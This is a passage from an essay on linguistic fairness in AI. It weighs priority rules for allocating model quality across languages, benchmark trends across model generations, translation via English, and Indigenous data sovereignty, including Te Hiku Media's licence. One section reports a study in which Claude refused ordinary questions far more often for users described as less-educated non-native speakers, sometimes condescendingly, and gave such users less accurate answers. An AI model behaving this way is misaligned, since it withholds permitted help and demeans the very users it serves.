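Researchers who compare multilingual models have proposed a much stricter kind of priority. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) describes a researcher who has tested two models in 15 languages. One model is better in 10 languages, the other is better in 3, and they tie in 2. The choice would be easy if one model did at least as well as the other in every language. When neither does, most researchers pick the model with the higher average, usually without saying why.

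Choudhury and Deshpande treat the choice of model as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many parties' interests into one decision, with the languages as the parties. They favour a rule, derived from the philosopher John Rawls, of choosing the model whose worst score is highest. Ties are broken by the second-worst score, then the third-worst, and so on.

The rule would have changed which model ranked first in some published comparisons. On XTREME, a set of multilingual tests from 2020, the model XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tasks. On labelling words by part of speech, it averaged 72.6 but scored only 15.9 in its worst language. Another model, MMTE, averaged 72.3 and scored at least 43.1 in every language. Losing 0.3 points on average to gain 27 in the worst case seems worthwhile. On recognising names, however, the rule also favours MMTE, which averaged 58.3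 to XLM-R's 65.4, because its worst score was 3.9 instead of 1.3. Both models are useless in their worst language on that task, so choosing MMTE would lower the average by seven points with almost no benefit in the worst case.

Choudhury and Deshpande support the rule with a mathematical result from economics, which shows that anyone who accepts certain conditions must maximise the worst score. One condition is that swapping the scores of two languages should make no difference, so the number of speakers cannot count. Another is that stretching or squeezing the scale in the same way for every language should not change the ranking of models. This rules out weighing the size of a gain in one language against the size of a loss in another. People who would choose plan B reject at least one of the conditions, so the proof is unlikely to persuade them.

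Their second, more practical argument is that nobody knows how important each language and task will be once a model is in use. In the least favourable case, only the worst score matters, so raising that score is the safest choice. This is sensible insurance for a model that a government will use for many years in many languages, but a very cautious way to decide every purchase. Choudhury and Deshpande also advise researchers to examine outliers before applying any rule, because one unreliable test in one language could otherwise decide the result.

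The measures rank the two plans as follows.

| Measure | Now | Plan B | Plan C | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M at τ = 1 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.975 | B |
| M at τ = 0.5 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 0.910 | B |
| M at τ = 0 | 0.567 | 0.633 | 0.700 | C |
| Gini (lower is better) | 0.353 | 0.316 | 0.159 | C |
| Sen welfare | 0.367 | 0.433 | 0.589 | C |
| Worst score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C |

In this example, the choice between counting languages and counting speakers matters more than the choice between equality and the total. The Gini and Sen figures in the table count languages, and they favour plan C. Counting speakers instead reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.35 to about 0.02, because almost everyone speaks language A. Both measures then favour plan B, and only the worst score and M at τ = 0 still favour plan C.

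Choudhury and Deshpande treat each language as an entity because existing tests measure linguistic tasks. They accept that if a language were taken to mean a group of people, the true measure would be usefulness to its speakers. Their approach is a reasonable way to compare models but a weaker basis for spending public money, which ought to go where it helps people.

### An adequate minimum

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more than others. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that having enough, for Frankfurt, means a reasonable contentment that differs with each person's aims and circumstances.

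In one of Frankfurt's examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only forty units are available. If the medicine is divided equally, everyone gets four units and dies, whereas an unequal division could save eight people. Similarly, a budget spread evenly over 7,000 languages might leave every language with a model too unreliable to use, while the same money could produce usable models for a few hundred.

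The example is a good argument against equal shares when there is not enough for everyone, but it does not establish the more controversial half of the doctrine, that inequality is harmless once everyone has enough. The 2016 paper also finds critical problems in Frankfurt's original arguments.

Sufficiency appeals to funders because it describes a job that someone could finish. The signatories of the Gates Foundation's 2026 joint commitment, for example, use the phrase "well enough". But Frankfurt's doctrine does not specify how much is enough, and the choice of threshold determines which plan is better. If a score of 0.5 is enough, speakers of language B already have enough, so plan B achieves nothing, while plan C brings the last group up to the threshold. If 0.7 is enough, plan B takes 100 million people past the threshold and plan C takes nobody past it.

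The minimum should also be higher for uses where a wrong answer does more harm, and it can rise over time. If employers come to expect work as fast as English speakers can do with their tools, a Hausa speaker may no longer be able to get a job using a model that was once good enough. Frankfurt treats adequacy as an absolute standard, but in a labour market it depends partly on what competitors have.

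### Measuring a language against what is achievable

A different way to set the target is to ask how well a model does in each language compared with what is realistic there. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, call a model fair if every language reaches the level that existing resources allow. They estimate this level, the performance potential, from the results of many models:

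potential = overall baseline + effect of the language + effect of the task

performance realisation ratio = the model's score ÷ the potential

A ratio of 1 means that the model does as well as a typical model in that language on that task. The coefficient of variation measures a model's unevenness. It is the standard deviation of the model's ratios across languages and tasks, divided by their average, and a lower value means less disparity.

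The method corrects a distortion in plain averages. Different tests cover different languages, so a language that appears only in an easy test can have a misleadingly high average. Haitian Creole ranked 10th of 53 languages by average score because its only test was one on which models generally did well. After adjusting for the difficulty of each test, Hu and colleagues ranked it 34th. Their rankings also agreed well with those from two other collections of tests.

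Their main finding is that better models do not necessarily perform more evenly across languages. They used 1,364 published results for 13 models and variants, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4 had an average ratio of 1.07 and a coefficient of variation of 0.23. The older and much smaller mBERT had a slightly lower average (1.04) but was slightly more even (0.19). The comparison is imperfect because mBERT had extra training on the tasks, while GPT-4 saw only a few examples in its prompt. Among OpenAI's own models, quality and evenness improved together. The coefficient fell from 0.46 for text-davinci-003 to 0.25 for GPT-3.5 and 0.23 for GPT-4. It fell much further, to 0.10, when GPT-4 worked on English translations of the questions. These results do not show that progress usually makes disparities worse.

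The definition of fairness is less convincing than the statistics. Hu and colleagues estimate a potential of 80 out of 100 for Dutch on a typical task and only 23 for Wolof, a major language of Senegal. A model that scored 80 in Dutch and 23 in Wolof would have a ratio of score to potential of 1 in both languages, and would count as perfectly fair. The potential is based on what existing models achieve, so if every developer neglects Wolof, the standard for Wolof will be low. The ratio can help show whether one developer serves Wolof worse than its competitors do, but not whether Wolof speakers get what they are owed.

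### The egalitarian reply

Egalitarians can accept most of these criticisms and still object to the results of setting priorities by speaker numbers alone. In the example, raising language C from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0 would add less than 0.001 to M at τ = 1, and raising language B by 0.01 would add slightly more. Any equally expensive project that improves B by 0.01 therefore comes first, and so does the next one. There will always be such projects for large languages, because each new product, such as a voice assistant or an agent that fills in forms, starts the work again, so speakers of C could wait for ever even if nobody decided that they should get nothing.

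This objection does not require believing that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit notes that deontic egalitarians can say the worse off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. The argument that developers and governments owe repair for gaps they caused has this form, so it avoids the levelling-down problem. Parfit also mentions that fairness may require allocating an indivisible good by a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. Ranking languages strictly by number of speakers gives small languages no chance, in the first round or any later one.

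The two plans in the example cost the same, but early improvements in a neglected language can be cheap, which weakens the objection somewhat. If plan C cost less than a fiftieth as much as plan B, it would do more good per dollar even with every speaker counted equally.

An experiment by Khanuja and colleagues suggests that dividing training data evenly among languages can also serve the most people. They trained models to recognise names using a fixed number of labelled examples, then measured performance in ten languages, weighting the scores by number of speakers. With 1,000 examples, the larger version of MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages, scored 60.4 when all the examples were in English and 74.1 when they were split evenly over seven languages. With 10,000 examples, all in English, it still scored only 70.5. A search for the best split, judged on both speaker-weighted performance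 and equality, also produced a nearly even one. The first examples in a neglected language apparently improve a model more than additional examples in a familiar one.

However, every language in that experiment had more than 35 million speakers. For languages like Bengali or Tamil, the same spending may often both help the most people and reduce inequality. But if funders consider only how many people a project helps, even a cheap project for a language with a few thousand speakers will usually lose to one for a larger language. The case for serving the smaller language has to rest on fairness or on the language's value to its community. A funder who accepts that case would need to set money aside for small languages before ranking other projects by number of speakers.

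## The argument that better general models and a common language will suffice

Setting money aside for individual languages would be wasteful if the language gap were closing anyway. People who expect it to close argue that each generation of general models improves in nearly every language, so a developer helps Yoruba speakers simply by building a better model. They add that where a model is still weak in a language, it can translate a question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. They also argue that anyone neither method helps can use a second language, as many speakers of small languages already do at work and at school.

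People who hold this view can accept that models serve some speakers badly today. Their strongest argument is that a ministry may spend two years building a model for one language and then find that a new general model, which cost it nothing to develop, works better in that language.

### How quickly general models have improved

This hope depends on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses what it learned from text in one language to respond in another. A model trained on English text about kidney disease can answer a Yoruba speaker's question about it without a Yoruba medical textbook, as long as it knows enough Yoruba to understand the question and phrase the answer. To the extent that transfer works, money spent on a model's general knowledge and reasoning benefits speakers of every language it can read.

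Early results were encouraging. OpenAI tested its models on a Hausa version of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 6.1 percent correctly, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 71.4 percent. The older model did worse than blind guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. The gap between English and Hausa scores shrank from about 54 points to less than 20. On a Yoruba version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the score rose from 28.3 to 51.1 percent.

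Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published results for more languages. The table below combines the figures it listed in October 2025 (the first five models) with those in the November 2026 version of *Multilingual support*, a page of its technical documentation (the last four). Each figure is a model's score on a translated exam as a percentage of its English score. Fable is the most capable of the newer models, followed by Opus, Sonnet and the cheaper Haiku.

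| Language | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Haiku 3.5 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Italian | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
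| French | 97.7 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Indonesian | 97.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 91.2 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| German | 97.1 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| Arabic | 96.9 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 84.7 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Korean | 96.4 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 97.0 |
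| Japanese | 96.2 | 95.6 | 95.0 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 95.8 | 94.2 | 89.3 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 85.9 | 72.9 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 83.9 | 64.7 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 76.4 | 76.7 | 64.9 | 46.1 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 |

The models improved most in the languages where they had been weakest. Opus 4's Yoruba score was 21.1 percent below its English score, while Opus 5.5's is 3.7 percent below and Fable 5.2's is 1.5 percent below. The gap shrank from 23.6 to 6.4 percent for Sonnet and from 53.9 to 13.0 percent for Haiku. These gains took about a year and a half from Opus 4's release in May 2025.

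Progress was not steady. Sonnet 4 did slightly worse relative to English than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, in German, Swahili and Yoruba. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which still listed models from 2025, Opus 4.1 reached 80.3 percent of its English score in Yoruba and Sonnet 4.5 reached 79.7 percent. Most of the improvement in the Opus and Sonnet lines came with later models.

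### Whether the change of test explains the improvement

Anthropic changed its test between the June and November tables, which could in principle account for some of the rise. The older tables used professional translations of MMLU in 14 languages. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam in school, university and professional subjects. The November table uses Global-MMLU, which extends the same exam to 42 languages.

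The switch probably matters little for the languages in the table. *Global MMLU* (2024), which introduced the newer test, reports reusing the existing professional translations for 14 languages where possible. The two sets of figures should therefore be based on largely the same questions. Dividing by each model's English score also removes most of the effect of a slightly easier or harder exam.

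Two other changes matter more. In November, Anthropic ran every model at "max" effort, the highest setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. In the older tables, most models also reasoned first, but Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 did not. Comparing Haiku 3.5 with Haiku 5.5 therefore exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Haiku 4.5, which did reason first, scored 52.7 percent in Yoruba and 78.3 percent in Swahili, so most of Haiku's gain in Yoruba still came after Haiku 4.5.

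Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7 percent of the questions behind any score. If it excluded 1.7 percent of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones, and Fable 5.2 would have got all the excluded questions wrong, the model's 98.5 percent for Yoruba would fall to about 96.8. Exclusions this small could change the order of the top few languages but not the trend.

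Results on Global-MMLU are enough to confirm the improvement. Based on the scores in Anthropic's May 2026 report on Opus 4.8, that model reached about 91 percent of the English level in Yoruba, and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 reached about 84 percent. Half a year later, Opus 5.5 reached 96.3 percent and Sonnet 5.5 reached 93.6 percent.

### OpenAI's and Google's models

The May report also compares Claude with models from Google and OpenAI, and gives the scores themselves. These are percentages of correct answers:

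| Language or group | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| 15 high-resource languages | 91.6 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| 14 mid-resource languages | 91.4 | 88.2 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| 12 low-resource languages | 87.4 | 79.2 | 90.3 | 88.3 |
| Igbo | 82.9 | 71.9 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Yoruba | 84.4 | 76.9 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| Chichewa | 85.6 | 72.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
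| Kyrgyz | 88.9 | 81.4 | 88.1 | 89.7 |
| Swahili | 89.2 | 83.4 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
| Amharic | 89.3 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but it reported that its own model scored below both rivals, so favouritism is not a major concern. Google also led the *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 93.2 percent on this shorter version of the test, which covers 16 languages.

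Counting wrong answers makes the gap look larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, got 5.7 percent of questions wrong in English and 11.6 percent in Yoruba, so a Yoruba speaker received about twice as many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 has probably reduced that ratio substantially. If it scores 95 percent in English, for example, it gets about 5 percent of questions wrong in English and 6.4 percent in Yoruba.

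This convergence is partly due to English scores already being close to the test's maximum, so any progress in other languages narrows the gap. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the English score fell from 93.4 to 92.9 percent, while the average for the 12 low-resource languages rose from 86.2 to 87.4 percent. English might pull ahead again on a harder exam.

### Whether progress came without special effort

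The argument holds only if the gap shrinks without anyone working on particular languages, and the published scores cannot establish that. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was investing in more multilingual tests and continuing research "to close the gap on low-resource languages". Some of the later improvement may have come from the kind of work that the argument's supporters consider unnecessary.

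Gains in languages that a developer does not track would be better evidence. Igbo, Somali and Malagasy do not appear in Anthropic's documentation tables, yet their scores rose by 1.6, 2.6 and 1.9 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, about as much as Yoruba's 1.5. This is consistent with a general improvement, but Anthropic was tracking those languages too, as part of the longer list it tested for its reports. A convincing check would be to write an exam in a language that no laboratory had tested or collected text for, and give it to several generations of models.

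Even such a result would not remove the need for some work on individual languages. Global-MMLU exists because volunteers and paid translators did that work, and without it nobody could have tracked the progress in Igbo.

### Translating the question into English first

The second part of the case is translation at the time of use. When a user asks a question in Kazakh, the system translates it into English, works out an answer in English, and translates the answer into Kazakh. One model can do all three steps, or a separate translation program can do the first and last. The model then reasons in the language in which it performs best and needs only enough Kazakh to translate.

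General models have become good at translation. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) compared Claude 3 Opus with Google Translate and with NLLB-54B, a large translation system from Meta. When translating into English, Claude beat both on a quarter of the language pairs tested, and some of the source languages had very little digital text. But the user also needs the answer translated back into their own language, and models are often better at understanding a language than at writing it.

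For older models the method could help a great deal. In the results that Hu and colleagues analysed, GPT-4 became much more even across languages when it worked on English translations of the questions. A small experiment suggests that the leading models no longer benefit. Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, wrote 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, 20 of them about Kazakh or Mongolian culture, and put them to eight models. Each model answered directly in Kazakh and Mongolian, and then again by way of English. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The figures are percentages of the maximum score:

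| Models | English | Kazakh, direct | Kazakh, via English | Mongolian, direct | Mongolian, via English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick | 92.2 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 | 91.2 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 75.3 | 79.7 |
| Aya Expanse | 82.3 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The five models in the top row, which Beibitkhan describes as trained mainly on English, did slightly worse with translation. Beibitkhan suggests that they already draw on English internally, so translating explicitly adds a step but no knowledge. The two Chinese models gained between 2 and 4 points. With 50 questions and two models, that equals two to four more perfect answers per 100, which could easily be chance or a quirk of the grader.

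Translating through English fails with a model like Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for 23 languages that include neither Kazakh nor Mongolian. When asked for Kazakh, it often wrote Kyrgyz. A model that cannot read or write a language cannot translate it either, so this method helps least where speakers most need help. A separate translation program could do the translating, but only for languages that have a good one.

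Aya Expanse also accounts for more than half of the gap that Beibitkhan reports. The average across all eight models fell by 13.8 points in Kazakh and 16.7 in Mongolian, but without Aya Expanse it would have fallen by about 6 and 8 points. The five models in the top row lost only 4 to 5 points, which supports the optimists, although 50 questions are too few to establish much.

Translation can also lose the point of a question. The Swahili exam question about four-line stanzas has the answer "tarbia". In English the natural answer is "quatrain", and a program that translates this back may produce a description or a borrowed word instead of the term a teacher expects. Errors in translating the question into English are worse, because the model then fluently answers a different question and the user never sees the English. Translation works best for questions whose answers do not depend on the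 language, such as how to calculate interest on a loan.

### A shared second language

The third and oldest part of the case is that if a few languages will always get the best service, people could learn one of those instead of waiting for models to improve in their own. The world's 7,000 languages form about 24.5 million possible pairs, but with one common second language, everyone would need to learn at most one more language.

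The best-known moral defence of a common language comes from Van Parijs. According to his university UCLouvain's page on his 2011 book, *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World*, he wants people to welcome the spread of English and speed it up, mainly because people who seek greater justice need a cheap way to communicate and organise across borders. In a reply to the book, Robichaud identifies two reasons that matter more to Van Parijs than convenience. A common language would let people around the world justify their political claims to each other, and it would make redistribution from rich to poor more politically feasible.

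Van Parijs thinks this arrangement is unfair as it stands. He objects that native English speakers get a free ride. When a Brazilian engineer spends years learning English, American engineers can then talk to her without learning Portuguese. He had earlier proposed that native speakers pay half of what others spend on learning, because two sides that gain equally from being able to talk should share the cost equally. He also objects that native speakers enjoy better opportunities, and that privileging one language can imply that the others are worth less. In the 2011 book, he argues that correcting the imbalance in learning costs does not require complicated redistribution.

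Applied to AI, his earlier proposal would have English-speaking countries pay for English teaching elsewhere, rather than for equal service in every language. Learning English brings much more than a better chatbot, including access to universities and employers. But most people do not speak English, and few adults could learn it easily. A child who starts lessons today will need years to become fluent, while Claude's performance in Yoruba rose from 79 to over 98 percent of its English level in about 18 months. If general models keep improving at anything like that rate, few people will need to learn English to use them.

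Better translation also weakens Van Parijs's argument, since software can now provide some of the cheap communication he wanted from a common language. It weakens his political reasons less, because they depend on people addressing one another directly. Those reasons support teaching more people English, but they don't justify giving those people a worse chatbot in their first language. In 2012, a Times Higher Education reviewer had already found his dismissal of smaller language groups' hopes "rather arbitrary".

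For many small communities, the realistic common language is a regional one, such as Spanish for Quechua speakers or Mandarin for Hakka speakers. The argument is much stronger in these cases because many people already know the larger language well, and frontier models are nearly as accurate in Spanish and Mandarin as in English on these exams. But they still lose the recognition and support for their own language that Patten says people also care about.

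### How models treat people with weaker English

People who follow the advice to use English may still get worse answers than native speakers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 on school science. They asked every question both on its own and after short descriptions of imaginary users, who varied in education, command of English and country of origin.

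On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as non-native speakers. On the science questions, Claude and Llama 3 again did worse for these users, though only at a loose standard of statistical significance, and GPT-4 showed no significant drop. Accuracy fell most for users with both little education and limited English.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when it had no description of the user. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. Sometimes Claude told the user that the question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues classified 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users as condescending, patronising or mocking.

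The experiment differs from ordinary use, since few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that their invented biographies were exaggerated and may have inflated the effect. The questions stayed the same, so the study measures how models react to a description of a person, not how well they understand a learner's mistakes. All three models are also long out of date. Still, chatbots that remember details about their users now have such descriptions without anyone typing them in. Developers could cheaply repeat the experiment on current models, and the results would matter to anyone who recommends English as the solution.

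### Who still gets worse service

The remaining gap mostly affects people who use cheaper models. In November 2026, Haiku 5.5 reached 87.0 percent of its English score in Yoruba, while Fable 5.2 reached 98.5 percent. If Haiku scores 90 percent in English, about 22 of every 100 answers in Yoruba are wrong, compared with 10 in English. A school or clinic with a small budget is likely to choose a cheaper model, and may turn down the reasoning setting to save more money. Anthropic's tables don't include results at lower reasoning settings.

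Optimists can reply that cheap models catch up quickly. Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba, relative to English, than Opus 4.1, the most capable model in the June table, and nearly as well as Opus 4.7, whose Yoruba score is 89 percent of its English score. Google's cheaper models may lag even less. On Artificial Analysis' test, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 92.7 percent without extended reasoning, half a point behind the leader, though an average over 16 mostly large languages can hide a poor result in one of them. On this evidence, users of cheap models are perhaps six months to a year and a half behind. That delay is tolerable for someone who wants help with homework, but less so for a patient who needs correct advice now.

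The exams also leave out much of what people want from a model. Choosing between four options requires a model to understand a language but hardly to write it, and Anthropic warns that its own tests may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness. Models can do worse on longer tasks, or on questions originally written in a language, than on an exam translated into it.

Other languages have no score at all. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, and even its low-resource group consists of languages such as Hausa, Amharic and Nepali, which have schools, newspapers and millions of speakers. Anthropic says that Claude can process "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters", the common standard for representing writing on computers. This claim is about availability rather than quality. The company advises developers to test any language they intend to use, but for most of the world's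 languages, somebody would first have to write the test.

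## The argument that communities should decide whether and how their languages are included

Some people want to ask a language's speakers before a model learns it. They care less about the model's scores in the language than about who controls and profits from the language's inclusion, and they think a community may reasonably refuse. People who argue for equality, priority or patience mostly assume that speakers gain when a model learns their language.

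Steven Bird, who trained in computer science and linguistics, spent about 30 years working on technology for endangered languages, including ways to record them as data. In *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology*, Bird (2020) criticises such work, including his own, for putting data ahead of what communities wanted. He describes a speech scientist who asked a linguist for recordings and translations but did not want the linguist's transcriptions or dictionary, because the challenge was to make a program work out an unknown language unaided. The scientist therefore had no reason to talk to the language's speakers either.

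Bird starts from Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination, which a United Nations declaration recognises. Bird argues that a community may choose to stop using its language. If it wants to develop the language, it should choose the programme itself and then bring in outside experts to support that programme.

Bird also doubts that language technology will save endangered languages. The organisers of a 2019 conference at UNESCO in Paris warned that people would use a language less and less if it missed out on such technology. Bird finds little evidence that 25 years of documenting endangered languages has done much to save them, and he notes that nobody systematically checks whether speech and language technology improves their chances of survival. There is therefore little evidence that AI either rescues languages or speeds up their decline.

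### Why oral communities may not want a chatbot

*Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios* (Bird, 2022) classifies languages by what people use them for. Standardised languages have an agreed spelling, formal schooling, a literature and mass media. Local languages are small, mainly oral and tied to a particular place. Speakers of local languages use contact languages, such as Aboriginal English, with outsiders. The label "low-resource" hides these differences. Bird quotes a researcher who finds it ridiculous to apply the term both to Tamil, with 75 million speakers and thousands of years of writing, and to Cree, with 75,000 speakers and few written texts.

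Bird's *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024) counts about 500 languages as institutional and the other 6,500 as oral. He gives several reasons why speakers of oral languages may not want what a text-based model offers. They do not look things up in their local language, because they can ask an elder, and they deal with the outside world in a contact language. Many also do not read or write the local language. In Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where Bird works, a new standard spelling for the Kunwinjku language made people less confident about writing, because they now knew there was a correct way to spell that they had not learned.

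A better translation program also can't fix advice that doesn't suit the people receiving it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Australian authorities told Aboriginal communities in Arnhem Land to wash their hands and stand apart from each other. Many people there lived in overcrowded houses, where they couldn't keep apart. Elders also objected that the authorities had bypassed them and addressed people as individuals rather than as families and clans. Bird suggests that "stay in your family groups" would have suited local life better.

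As evidence of what communities want, Bird quotes Kuhn, a Canadian researcher. Apart from the Inuit, no Indigenous community that Kuhn's team had spoken with showed much interest in machine translation between its ancestral language and English or French. Communities were more interested in tools that would help people learn and use the language.

Bird's later work shows what he would do instead. In Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people, he asked eight residents to lead him past the same 18 places and explain them in Kunwinjku, which produced an hour and 41 minutes of recordings. The guides received the standard rate for cultural work, and the recordings stay in the community. A laboratory could do almost nothing with them, because they make little sense unless the listener is standing where the guide stood, and Bird left them incomplete so that newcomers would still have to ask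 people questions.

This is weak evidence for a claim about 6,500 languages. Bird's experience comes mostly from one region, and he accepts that the details were specific to it. Kuhn's remark is based on conversations rather than a survey, and the Inuit are a sizeable exception. Models that can process and produce speech weaken the objection about writing, though not the one about meaning. Bird's scheme also relies on bilingual people to pass messages on. That may work well for a tsunami warning, but a woman may not want her nephew to interpret a private medical question.

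Bird also thinks developers should support the 500 institutional languages in all their regional varieties, including local kinds of English that speech recognition handles badly. That would include national languages such as Amharic, so his argument is no reason to neglect them. For speakers of the smallest languages, his position is close to that of people who recommend a shared second language, except that he wants developers to adapt to the way people already speak that language.

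### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te reo Māori, the Māori language, has a standard spelling and official status in New Zealand, and many of its speakers want technology in it. The dispute there is about who should build it. Te Hiku Media is a charitable media organisation that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of the country. It began as a radio station in 1990 and recorded fluent speakers for decades. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku Media (2022) explains that one reason to put the archive online was that 84 percent of the members of these iwi live outside the region. Staff found transcribing the recordings by hand laborious, so they decided to teach computers to do it.

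To build a system that transcribes Māori, Te Hiku needed people to read known phrases aloud, so that a program could match sounds to text. According to *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, Te Hiku first explained the project to elders and recorded them. It then ran a public campaign to record many more voices, including those of children and second-language speakers. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases. The system transcribes Māori with 92 percent accuracy and speech that mixes Māori and English with 82 percent, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

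Meanwhile, the American translation company Lionbridge was offering to pay Māori speakers for recordings to help it develop speech recognition. 1News reported the dispute in *Free te reo language software developer upset about multinational’s forays* (2018). Te Hiku's general manager, Peter-Lucas Jones, objected that such companies translate apps into Indigenous languages "and sell that back" to the people who speak them. Lionbridge replied that technology often leaves out minority languages and that its work was important for the future of Māori.

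Te Hiku's leaders compare the offer to the loss of Māori land. In an article by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, Jones calls data "the new land". The comparison is imperfect, since copying a recording does not take it away from anyone. But whoever gets the data first can build the first good product, attract the users and then charge the community for access. Te Hiku feared losing the chance to build that product more than losing the recordings.

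Refusing Lionbridge did not keep the language out of other companies' models. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in September 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that this included 1,381 hours of Māori. The whole Te Hiku archive has around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025). The archive surely has better recordings of native speakers, but the comparison shows how little a community can protect once its broadcasts and videos are online.

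### What the kaitiakitanga licence allows and forbids

Kaitiakitanga roughly means guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from, without claiming to own them. It decides on requests according to Māori custom and wants any benefit to go back to those people. The wider principle behind this is data sovereignty, a community's authority over how others collect, license and use data about it or in its language.

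Te Hiku has written separate versions of the licence for its different tools. Outside developers can apply to use its speech tools over the internet without getting a copy of the recordings or the model. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, reports that applicants must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, to mine Māori data, or in any other way that conflicts with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, also prohibits using the tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Users remain the guardians of recordings they upload and choose whether Te Hiku may use them to improve its services.

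Kukutai does not list making money among the prohibitions. A company could apparently sell an app that uses Te Hiku's speech recognition, if Te Hiku approved, but it could not use the service to train a competitor. The licence therefore serves more to let Te Hiku choose its partners and keep its bargaining power than to ban commerce. Te Hiku also accepts restrictions on its own work. A release from RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, attaches conditions to recordings supplied to Te Hiku, including no financial gain from access to them and no reuse beyond what the parties agreed.

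An ordinary open licence lets anyone copy and adapt the data and usually sell the result, often with credit as the only condition. Te Hiku Media rejects this approach in its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, explaining that most Indigenous people lack the money and computing power to benefit from open tools and data, so opening them would mainly help those who already have both.

The licence has two practical weaknesses. Te Hiku calls it a "living license" and may change it, so a developer planning a product for several years cannot be sure of the future terms. The licence is also a contract that binds only those who sign it, so it can stop a partner from misusing the tools but offers little protection against a company that collects Māori speech elsewhere on the web. Kukutai points out that New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective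 privacy.

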